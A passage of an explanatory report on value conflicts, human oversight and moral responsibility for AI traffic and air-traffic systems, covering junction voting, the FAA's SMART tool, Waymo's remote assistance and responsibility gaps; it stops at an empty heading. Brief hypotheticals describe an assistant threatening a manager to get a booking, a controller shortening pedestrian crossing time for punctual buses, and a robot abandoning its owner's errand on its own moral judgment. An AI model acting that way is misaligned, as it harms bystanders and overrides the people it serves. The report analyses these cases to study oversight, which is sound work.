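All the votes were simulated, and each car kept the preference it was assigned, although part of the case for voting is that drivers stuck at a red light would change their minds. Korecki and colleagues argue that lying can't help a voter when there are only two options. That is true if drivers care only about which aim guides the junction. But a driver who normally wants fewer stops could vote for shorter waits while sitting at a red light, just to make the light more likely to change. A fleet company could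 also have all its cars vote the same way.

A follow-up paper, *Democratizing traffic control in smart cities* (Korecki, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), moved from one junction to networks of city streets. Road users voted on which of several trained controllers would run a junction, and the results were good on several goals instead of excellent on one and poor on the rest.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) addresses a related kind of dishonesty. If a system favours people with urgent trips, everyone has a reason to exaggerate their urgency, and people who always leave on time lose out to those who are often late. The paper proposes "karma", a credit that people spend to go first and earn by giving way, so claiming urgency now leaves them less credit for later trips.

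Other researchers want to identify which groups disagree before anyone combines their preferences. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use people's comparisons to learn how much weight each person gives each value, then group people with similar weights and train a policy for each group. Grouping avoids averages that represent nobody, such as a weight of 0.5 for safety when half the residents give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The method assumes people largely agree on what each value means, and the researchers tested it in synthetic environments. A junction has only one set of lights, so a city would still have to choose among the groups' policies.

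### Planning for conflicts in advance

Instead of putting every conflict through one formula, designers can look for likely conflicts beforehand and decide which ones the system may resolve alone. They first need a definition. Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, say that two fully informed agents A and B are in conflict if three conditions hold:

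- A would achieve all its goals if B did what A asked.
- B would achieve all its goals if A did what B asked.
- No course of action achieves both sets of goals.

In an example from Damm and colleagues, car A has an obstacle ahead and wants to move into the left lane, where car B is coming up behind. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its laser sensor indicates that B is slow. If B is fast, pulling out behind it meets A's goals, so one message from B about its speed can end the conflict, which existed only in A's beliefs. Damm and colleagues have the cars share observations first, then plans, then goals. The cars negotiate over which goals to give up only if all this fails. The negotiation uses a numerical value for each combination of goals, and these values have to reflect morality and law, so the problem of choosing weights comes back.

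Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, build on this definition. They say a conflict occurs when, given an agent's beliefs, no available strategy is clearly better than the others at meeting the goals. In a value conflict, every option compromises some value that matters. They model this by adding an imaginary second agent whose goals are the vehicle's moral and social obligations. Unlike another driver, this agent can't obstruct the vehicle, so the vehicle can always ignore it.

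It is an open question how often a vehicle may put efficiency ahead of the environment before it counts as misaligned. Rakow and colleagues suggest rules such as putting the environment first for more than half of the distance travelled. But a vehicle could satisfy that rule by saving fuel only where this didn't slow it down.

Their main proposal is the Value-Aligned Operational Design Domain, or VODD. To an ordinary operational design domain, it adds the goals that the vehicle may sacrifice on its own authority, their order of importance, and the conditions under which someone else must decide. This is their motorway example:

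| Part of the VODD | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vehicle may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, none of which ranks above the others |
| To enter | It does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| To remain | Traffic is normal, no exit is planned within 30 seconds, and the destination is the same |
| Ask the driver | It is 85 per cent confident that the trip will exceed the driver's limit of 20 per cent extra time |
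| Hand over control | It is 70 per cent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds |

On a 60-minute trip, the vehicle may slow down to save fuel as long as it expects to arrive within 72 minutes. It carries on if it is 60 per cent confident of arriving later than that, but asks at 85 per cent. The threshold for handing over control is lower, which makes sense because a late handover is more dangerous than a late question. Priorities can also change with the trip. *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025), a plain account by the same researchers, suggests putting punctuality above saving fuel on the way to an important meeting and perhaps the reverse on a leisure trip.

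Rakow and colleagues report no experiment or simulation of a VODD. Nobody has shown that a vehicle can recognise value conflicts in time, explain them to a driver during a handover, or keep to the agreed priorities. The closest evidence comes from outside transport. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a tool that found conflicts between ethical and functional requirements for a network of body sensors. In this very small test, two requirements experts and the system's engineer then used the tool's output to negotiate solutions.

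The idea would also need to change to suit a junction. In the motorway example, the driver sets the limit on extra time, while the people stuck behind a slow, fuel-saving car have no say. No single person can speak for everyone waiting at a junction, so the VODD would have to name an outside authority.

To learn what bothers cyclists, designers simulate a vehicle programmed to give little weight to their comfort, look for overtakes that are legal but unpleasant, and show them to cyclists. The cyclists might then mention things the designers had not considered, such as noise or spray from a wet road. A signal engineer could easily adapt this part of the proposal for people who use a crossing.

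### Why moral agreement would not be enough

Baum (2025) argues in *Disentangling AI Alignment* that these conflicts can arise even when people agree about morality. In the paper's thought experiment, philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everybody accepts it, and engineers build it into household robots. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the robot goes to build wells instead, because the theory puts helping those in greatest need ahead of running errands for a comfortable family. A robot taxi built on the same theory might abandon its passenger to help someone in greater need.

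Baum calls this normative pluralism, in which whole domains conflict, such as morality, law, social custom and the user's wishes, each with its own standards. In value pluralism, by contrast, the conflict is between values within one domain, as speed and clean air might conflict within morality. A driver rushing a sick child to hospital at three in the morning may have a strong moral claim to a green light, but the law may still require the full clearance time, and the operator may have reserved priority for ambulances.

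A claim that a system is "aligned" is therefore incomplete until somebody states the standard and who judges whether the system meets it. Baum adds that it matters whether the claim covers only the result or also how the system achieved it. An assistant that books the right restaurant by threatening the manager has produced the outcome its owner wanted. Likewise, a bus department might be pleased with punctual buses until it learned that the controller had been giving pedestrians less time to cross.

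Treating these demands as different in kind affects the design. Sifakis separates norms, which define what is permitted, from values, which define what is preferred. But he then gives the example of a vehicle that weighs legality along with safety, comfort and efficiency. This makes the law a soft constraint, when it should be a hard one.

One reply to Baum is that a good moral theory would already include reasons to keep promises and obey fair laws. Such a theory would not send the taxi away, and every conflict would then be a moral one that it could settle. Baum allows for this reply, since philosophers dispute whether there is a single answer to what an agent ought to do all things considered. A traffic authority can't wait for philosophers to agree. It has to obey the law and answer to voters even when its engineers are sure they are morally right.

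### Who may decide

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) asks who has the right to choose an AI system's values when people hold competing ones. Engineers already make many of these choices, often without noticing, as when they choose the unit for waiting time. They also know best what effects each option would have. Gabriel and Ghazavi hold that designers carry some responsibility because no large-scale technology is neutral between values. But engineers have no mandate to rank the public's interests, and good intentions don't give them one. Korinek and Balwit point out that an altruist becomes a dictator by misjudging what society wants or failing to notice that its wants have changed.

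Elected authorities have a better claim because voters can remove them, but their record is not reassuring. Gabriel and Ghazavi recall that Bill Hartsfield, the mayor of Atlanta, wanted a new motorway to be the boundary between the city's white and Black neighbourhoods. Elections can let a majority build what it prefers at a minority's expense, and they leave out children and people who commute from elsewhere.

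Voting inside a council can go wrong even when everyone means well. Suppose three councillors rank buses, cars and pedestrians as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Buses | Cars | Pedestrians |
| Councillor 2 | Cars | Pedestrians | Buses |
| Councillor 3 | Pedestrians | Buses | Cars |

Two of the three put buses above cars, two put cars above pedestrians, and two put pedestrians above buses. Each option loses to one of the others, so the winner depends on which pair the council votes on first. Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under some reasonable conditions, the only general method of combining rankings that avoids such problems is to let one person decide.

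Korinek and Balwit respond that society can still agree on part of the ranking. They formally define a system as socially aligned if it respects the choices on which people generally agree, and rights are a common way to write those choices down. People could generally agree on a limit on waiting times, but whether a bus should go before a queue of ten cars would remain a political choice.

Road users have the most direct experience of a junction, and a live poll could respond within seconds. But Korecki and colleagues poll only vehicles on the incoming lanes, so pedestrians and residents have no vote, and a full bus would have only one. A phone app could add pedestrians who have phones, but it would miss people who have stopped using the crossing because it feels too dangerous, and they may have the strongest complaint.

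Residents can speak up for people who walk or stay at home, and they notice when traffic moves into side streets. But they can also agree among themselves to send that traffic to the next neighbourhood. Korinek and Balwit observe that smaller groups generally find it easier to agree, so a narrower consultation is likely to produce clearer instructions but leaves out more people. Meetings also favour people with free evenings.

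A common answer to conflicts over values is a fair public process. Baum sets out the argument that because people disagree deeply about morality and nobody should impose values on others, the values AI systems need should come from open deliberation that yields rules no reasonable person could reject. That standard is very demanding for traffic, where reasonable people often reject each other's views on matters such as bus lanes.

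An elected authority should probably set the limits and the main priorities, because it answers to the people who lose time as well as to those who gain it. It should publish them, have engineers report the trade-offs of each, and seek the views of people who don't drive before it decides. Drivers could still vote within those limits. At the two-road junction, they could choose every five seconds between fewer stops and shorter waits, but a 120-second cap on waiting would turn the other road's light green however they voted.

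## Human oversight in practice

An elected authority can set limits and priorities, but its members aren't in the control room when a storm closes a flight route or a driverless taxi stops in the road. Operators usually promise that a trained person will check the AI at such moments. In two American cases from 2026, that person had opposite roles. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make the decisions using suggestions from software, while the software in Waymo's driverless taxis makes its own decisions with advice from people.

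### What SMART proposes, and to whom

The FAA's SMART tool works mostly before aircraft take off. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that runs alongside existing systems. It uses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict where too many flights will need the same space, and recommends routes and departure times. It takes in about 200 data streams, including one on controller staffing. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots. It is therefore unlikely to invent facts as a chatbot can, although its forecasts can still be wrong.

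SMART is supplied by Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already makes software for airline dispatchers. In June 2026 the company won a 12-year contract worth about $875 million, and the FAA began using SMART at three Washington-area airports on 21 September. According to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, the first planned use was to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather.

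AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* explains that each recommendation goes through three groups of people. FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. The FAA says these managers can "accept or pass on" a suggestion, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

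Traffic managers plan the flow of flights, such as how many should reach Reagan National at five o'clock and which way they should go round a storm, while controllers talk to pilots and keep their aircraft apart. SMART is for traffic managers, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that its purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

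A bad recommendation should therefore be much more likely to cause a delay than a collision, but it can still add to controllers' work. Suppose SMART predicts that a storm will clear a western route by five o'clock, and managers agree to send a dozen flights that way. If the storm lingers, the controller for that airspace has to guide the extra aircraft around it, even though nobody asked that controller about the plan.

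Phillip Buckendorf, the supplier's chief executive, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, "The machine never makes a decision." The software does the computation, and a traffic manager judges the result. He is probably right that the manager gives the order, but the computation already includes choices about how to compare plans. If one plan delays a single flight by 30 minutes and another delays ten flights by 4 minutes each, software that minimises total delay will recommend the first. A manager who sees only the recommendation may never learn that the second plan existed. The FAA lists punctuality, fuel and capacity among SMART's benefits, but its fact sheet gives no weights for trading one against another.

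### Objections from controllers and Congress

When SMART launched, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool and so could not comment on its effect on controllers (WVIA, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, went further. In a statement on launch day, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), he objected that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them to use the tool. He wanted the FAA to suspend SMART until controller feedback and independently verified stress tests showed it was safe.

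*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers that again asked for a pause. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he repeated his demand for controller feedback and independent tests.

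The lawmakers also wrote that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all. Officials told Davis's outlet that testing, employee training and assessments had come before the national expansion. Both accounts could be true if the SMART specialists received the training but the controllers did not.

The FAA's best reply is that controllers don't use SMART, so they don't need training on it. Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the tool is separate from the systems in towers and control centres. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transport committee, answered that the unions should then be saying the same, but they were saying the opposite. The union's September statement was more cautious than Larsen suggested. Even so, controllers know which airspace becomes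 hard to manage in bad weather, and a planner would want that knowledge before sending extra flights there.

### Fifty days of results

The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November. It reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those savings total 30 hours and roughly 14,000 gallons over 50 days, with between three and four flights rerouted a day.

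These figures reveal little about how well the human review works. If SMART made 185 recommendations and staff accepted 180, the recommendations may have been excellent, or the staff may have been approving almost anything. If it made 900, staff rejected four out of five. The FAA would need to publish how many recommendations staff rejected, why, and what happened to those flights. The savings also depend on an estimate of how each flight would have fared on its original route.

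The FAA expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford said in December that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines and had expanded it because aviation companies and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. When a congressman asked which benchmarks showed that SMART was ready, Bedford mentioned a safety officer working with the project but named no benchmark. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that 23 House Democrats had already asked Congress's audit office to find out whether measurable standards existed.

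Three days after the expansion, a communications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped at a school bus in Austin, Texas. Its software sent a request for help to a remote worker, who gave it wrong information, and the car then passed the bus. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reported this sequence based on the work of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road.

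Waymo says its remote staff give the automated system context and suggestions but don't drive. The system keeps control throughout, and the staff have no joystick or other remote controls. This is remote assistance rather than remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance.

The distinction is accurate about who steers the car but less helpful about who decided to pass the bus. The car stood still until the worker answered and then drove on, so the answer probably mattered, even though Waymo would class it as a suggestion. The car's first action in Austin was the safe one, and the worker's mistake helped to undo it, whereas people usually imagine human oversight as a person catching a machine's mistake.

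A car's software could give such an answer less weight. Suppose the software estimates from its camera images that there is a 90 per cent chance the bus's red lights are flashing, or odds of 9 to 1. A worker who is right 95 per cent of the time then says the lights are off. If the worker's errors are independent of the cameras' errors, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1, which leaves a 32 per cent chance that the lights are flashing. That is far too high to justify passing the bus, although the worker is more reliable than the cameras.

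A simpler rule would let remote staff make the car more cautious near a school bus but never less cautious. The car would wait until the bus left or the car's sensors clearly showed that the bus's lights were off. This would usually delay the car by a minute or two. A broken-down bus with its lights stuck on could hold the car much longer, so Waymo might need a second worker to confirm any exception to the rule.

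Remote assistance also works only if the car's software detects that it needs help. The federal road safety regulator has documented 22 reports of unexpected behaviour by Waymo cars, including passing a school bus with its stop arm out, entering a motorway construction zone and driving on the wrong side of the road. If the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence, nothing triggers a request for help, however good the remote staff are.

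### Time and a second source of information

A person can check an AI only if they have time to understand the situation. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over from an automated car at 70 miles an hour. There was no emergency and the drivers could choose when to take over, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer, so a handover designed for the average driver would not give slower drivers enough time.

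A remote worker also has to make sense of a street they have just started looking at. Remote help therefore works much better for a car that has already stopped safely than for one about to hit something. SMART's reviewers have a far easier job because the tool can plan hours or days ahead.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. The FAA promotes SMART as a single shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity. This should help airlines and managers agree on a plan, but it makes a shared error harder to notice. Bedford told the December hearing that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and he argued that SMART's forecasts could have helped. They might have, but if SMART's forecast also lagged behind a storm, three groups of reviewers looking at it would all approve the same bad route.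 A pilot's report from near the storm would be a better check.

Three groups of reviewers will catch far fewer bad recommendations if each relies on the one before. Suppose SMART makes 40 bad recommendations and each group independently catches half of those it sees. The first group lets 20 through, the second 10 and the third 5. If the second and third groups assume the first has already checked, all 20 that the first group missed go through.

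Independent information helps only if people use it, and experiments on automation bias have found that they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of one's own checks. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the instruments themselves. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments were correct.

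Experienced professionals can also rely too heavily on automated advice. In simulations published in 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved performance and reduced workload when it was reliable. When it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. SMART does not separate aircraft, so the result doesn't carry over exactly, but its reviewers face the same temptation to over-rely on it after a long run of good advice.

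### Refusal, workload and practice

Local managers have the formal authority to refuse a SMART recommendation, but refusing may have personal consequences. A manager who rejects a route has to explain any delays that follow, while delays after accepting one can be attributed to the forecast. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that lawmakers also cited claims of possible retaliation against FAA staff who raised safety concerns about the tool. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. If the claims are true, the right to refuse is weaker than the FAA's description suggests.

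Giving people authority without information can also be dangerous. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives Bedford's account of the November shutdown. According to Bedford, a technician for the contractor L3Harris was trying to install a router and did not know that the main fibre line had a fault. In his account, the technician overrode a warning sign without knowing what it meant and forced the change through, and a flood of signals on the backup line brought down the network. L3Harris instead describes an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade.

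Workload determines how much attention each decision gets. In its first 50 days, SMART produced a few reroutes a day, which left enough time for review. If the national version made 450 recommendations a day, one would arrive every 3.2 minutes on average. If a proper check took ten minutes, the FAA would need more than three people checking at all times, without allowing for breaks or busy periods. Controllers don't review SMART's output, but the agency is already thousands of certified controllers short, so its facilities have few staff to spare for reviewing it.

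Average demand is a poor guide to how many workers a remote-assistance centre needs. Waymo provides more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 1,500 an hour. If one ride in ten produced a two-minute request, an average of five workers would be busy at any time. But requests come in clusters, because one closed street can stop many cars. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, firefighters reported up to five Waymo cars obstructing emergency routes within 20 minutes, in addition to one that had already blocked an ambulance.

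Finally, people need practice at stepping in. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but many apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

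Telling SMART's reviewers to stay alert would probably help little, for the same reason. The FAA could instead put deliberately bad recommendations into training exercises and record how many the reviewers catch. It could also have them plan some stormy afternoons without the tool, because a manager who has forgotten how to plan can hardly judge the tool's plans.

### Approval, exceptions and the power to stop

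Human oversight takes three main forms, which operators can combine.

| Form | What the person does | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Agrees before anything happens | Decisions are few and slow | Approval becomes a habit |
| Supervision by exception | Steps in after an alarm or a request for help | Problems are easy to recognise | The software is wrong and raises no alarm |
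| Authority to stop | Switches the system off or restricts it | There is a safe state to return to | Stopping creates a new danger |

Staff cannot approve every action at traffic signals. With one decision per signal every ten seconds, Tees Valley's 196 signals would need about 1.7 million approvals a day. Engineers can instead approve the timing limits and priorities in advance, as they do with Green Light's suggestions, and then review only the cases that set off an alarm. The alarm should go off when somebody has waited too long, regardless of how the controller scores its own performance. It also has to be rare enough for staff to take seriously. If one decision in 10,000 set it off, the control room would get about 170 alarms a day, or one every eight and a half minutes.

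Signal staff should also be able to switch a junction to a fixed timetable. This is safe but can slow traffic, as it did in the Esslingen simulation. A duty manager who expects gridlock will hesitate to switch, so the city needs to keep its timetables up to date even if it rarely uses them.

Approval of each action suits airspace planning best, because it involves relatively few decisions and most can wait several minutes. For meaningful human control, the approver must also understand the system and their own role in it. The FAA can stop using SMART without stopping aircraft, as long as staff have another way to plan. SMART now works alongside older systems, but it is part of a larger platform, Flow Management Data and Services, that will replace the existing traffic flow system, so today's fallback will eventually disappear. In their November letter, the lawmakers asked what backups exist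 for an outage, and the FAA should have an answer before it retires the old system.

Controllers may have only seconds to act when keeping aircraft apart. An AI that proposed each instruction for approval could slow them down or encourage them to agree without checking. SMART's separation from this work is therefore a safeguard, provided the FAA maintains that separation as the tool expands.

A driverless car has to avoid collisions by itself, because no remote worker can react in time. More human intervention would not necessarily make it safer. Centrum.cz cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Supervision by exception suits slower problems, such as a blocked lane, if the rules prevent a remote worker's mistaken answer from overriding a safe stop.

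Cars in a fleet run the same software, so one fault can affect all of them, and someone also needs to be able to restrict many cars at once. A recall over cars driving into motorway construction zones covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles by June 2026, far more than remote staff could correct one at a time. If the software had trouble with school buses, the operator could keep the whole fleet away from schools at the start and end of the school day until engineers had fixed the problem.

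Stopping the cars where they are is not always safe, though. The ambulance on its way to the Austin shooting had to change route because a stopped Waymo car blocked the street, and a police officer eventually drove the car into a garage. Emergency crews therefore need a quick way to get a car moved as well as stopped, which is partly why California now requires companies to answer them within 30 seconds.

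## Moral responsibility for what the system does

The staff who oversee an AI system may lack the time or information to prevent an accident, and its developers may be unable to predict how it will behave. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) concluded that some machines will cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

### A late ambulance and nobody to blame

Matthias's argument goes roughly like this:

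1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual describes how the machine behaves, so the operator is responsible when it behaves that way and the maker is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so the maker can no longer predict what it will do and the operator has no reliable manual.
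4. Neither of them therefore has enough knowledge or control to deserve blame for what it does.

Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. One of his examples, a lift system in an office tower, is close to a traffic signal. The system learns to minimise waiting times, then leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. A system that learns by trial and error will make errors, so the long wait does not show that the manufacturer did a bad job.

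Suppose a signal controller keeps learning in service, and during roadworks it learns to keep the main road's light green for longer. One night an ambulance waits three minutes on the side street, and the patient dies because of the delay. The supplier says its algorithm was sound and the change came from traffic conditions new to the algorithm. The city followed the manual, and the duty manager received no alarm.

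These excuses are weaker than they look. Anyone could have predicted that ambulances would use the side street, even if nobody could have predicted that particular wait. If the controller had no ambulance detection and no limit on waiting, the people who installed it are to blame for installing it that way. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, saying that the lift manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. A supplier can also train the controller in simulation and fix its policy before installation, so that the system on the street is the one its engineers tested.

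The argument is stronger if everybody took care. Suppose the city had fitted ambulance detection and the supplier had simulated 10,000 ambulance trips without one long wait. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. With 20 ambulance trips a day, that rate would mean about two long waits a year. The engineers would know that such a wait might happen, but not when, where or why.

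### Is blame always due?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. They reject the assumption that somebody must deserve blame whenever an autonomous machine does serious harm. If the risk was acceptable and everyone took proper care, the harm is tragic but nobody is to blame. If the risk was too high, the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed it deserve indirect blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp see the real problem as a "control gap", in which a machine has less control over its own behaviour than is morally required.

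On this view, the city should ask whether two long waits a year is an acceptable risk, which it might be if the old signals caused ten. But Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm. The disagreement is partly about whether learning machines will make such cases so common that they undermine the practice of holding people responsible. A favourable comparison with the old signals also doesn't explain to the patient's family what happened, and they may want an explanation more than someone to blame.

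Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that people can have legitimate excuses, but deny that learning machines created the problem or that blame is the only thing at stake. Bureaucracies and companies were already dividing decisions among so many people that nobody was clearly at fault. Replacing the learned controller with a fixed timetable would not help much if five departments had each set part of the timetable. AI makes the problem worse because its decisions can be hard to predict or explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which might appear in the ambulance case as follows:

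| Gap | What is missing | In the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no good excuse | The supplier, the city and the duty manager all have excuses |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The duty manager cannot tell the family why the light stayed red |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to a public forum | Councillors refer every question to a supplier that keeps its software secret |
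| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to meet it | Engineers watch average delay and nobody checks ambulance waits |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that explained every red light would help the duty manager answer the family, but engineers could still ignore ambulances. A law that made the supplier pay would compensate the family but wouldn't tell them what happened. Matthias has since put more emphasis on corporate power, and argued in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

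### Taking responsibility at will

In 2022, Maximilian Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that AI leaves responsibility gaps, and asked whether a person could close one simply by taking responsibility, much as people give consent by saying so. He argued that people can make themselves answerable in this way, even after the harm has happened, but cannot make themselves liable to blame and punishment. The head of the city's signals department could do this for the ambulance delay and would then owe the family an explanation. Kiener does not dispute Matthias's conditions for blame, but he denies that every form of responsibility depends on them.

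A company could abuse this by choosing a junior employee to answer for the system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, avoid the problem by tying answerability to a person's role. They discuss AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve each one. Whoever deploys such an agent sets in advance its rules, its values and the conditions for calling in a human. That person must answer for the results even if they are not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. A council that sets the limits for a junction is in much the same position.

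Baum and colleagues also separate failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, because responsibility lies in a different place for each. In the ambulance case, the council may never have set a rule for ambulances (specification), or an engineer may have programmed the rule for the wrong street (translation). The controller may have broken a correct rule (compliance), or staff may have ignored logs of earlier delays (inspection). An investigator could tell these apart only if the city had kept the original instruction, the programmed rule and the logs.

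### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a standard for building systems, meant to prevent the responsibility gap. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason when it would behave differently if the reason were different. An engineer could test this by replaying the traffic from the night of the delay with a delivery van in place of the ambulance. If the signals behave exactly as they did that night, the controller was not tracking the reason for letting an ambulance through.

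A system can track immediate reasons, such as turning a light green for an ambulance, and miss more distant ones, such as getting patients to hospital alive. A controller that gave every ambulance a green light would still fail to track the distant reason if the traffic it released blocked the hospital entrance.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. A duty manager who has never learned how the controller behaves in heavy traffic does not meet this condition. If nobody else does either, the city should not have switched the controller on, and whoever made that decision can be to blame for it.

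### Building human reasons into a car

Suryana's (2026) doctoral thesis from Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, implements tracking in software. Suryana first interviewed experts on automated vehicles and identified 13 categories of reasons that should influence a car's manoeuvres. The experts consistently put safety first, and often gave traffic rules less weight when the rules conflicted with other goals.

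In the first experiment, a simulated car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means entering the oncoming lane. The software scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people:

- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its lane and falls as it crosses the line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
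- The driver's score falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

After those 10 seconds, the driver's score is *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the time spent following closely. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the car plans a new path, and the planner can temporarily reduce its penalty for entering the other lane.

Without the scores, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With them, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car then overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

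The car responded to a human reason, the driver's impatience, but broke a traffic rule in doing so. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, object to designing cars that routinely break rules as human drivers do. Traffic rules have indirect democratic approval, and designers have no authority to replace them. Mecacci and colleagues accept that some breaches are justified, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a collision, but doubt that cars will soon be able to judge which ones.

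A second experiment scored four possible paths: staying behind the cyclist, or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights for the three people, overtaking with the small gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. This ranking fits poorly with the experts' view that safety comes first. Suryana adds a balance factor to discourage weightings that neglect someone. But for any given set of weights, the factor multiplies every path's score by the same amount, so it cannot make a safer path score best.

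Tracing was harder to build in, and Suryana only evaluated it. In a simulator study, 24 people drove with steering software that headed for a motorcyclist without warning at some point in every automated trip. In one version the driver and the software steered together, and in the other the software stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel hard enough. Those who shared the steering reacted faster and rated their control about one point higher on a ten-point scale, but they did not feel significantly more responsible. The tests confirmed only one of the 15 predicted links between driving data and people's ratings. Steering data alone therefore cannot show whether a driver accepts responsibility.

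The scoring method could work at a junction, with scores for pedestrians, bus passengers and ambulance crews. But tracing responsibility to a person would be harder than in a car, which has one person at the wheel. The nearest person to a junction may be a duty manager watching hundreds of signals.

### The moral crumple zone

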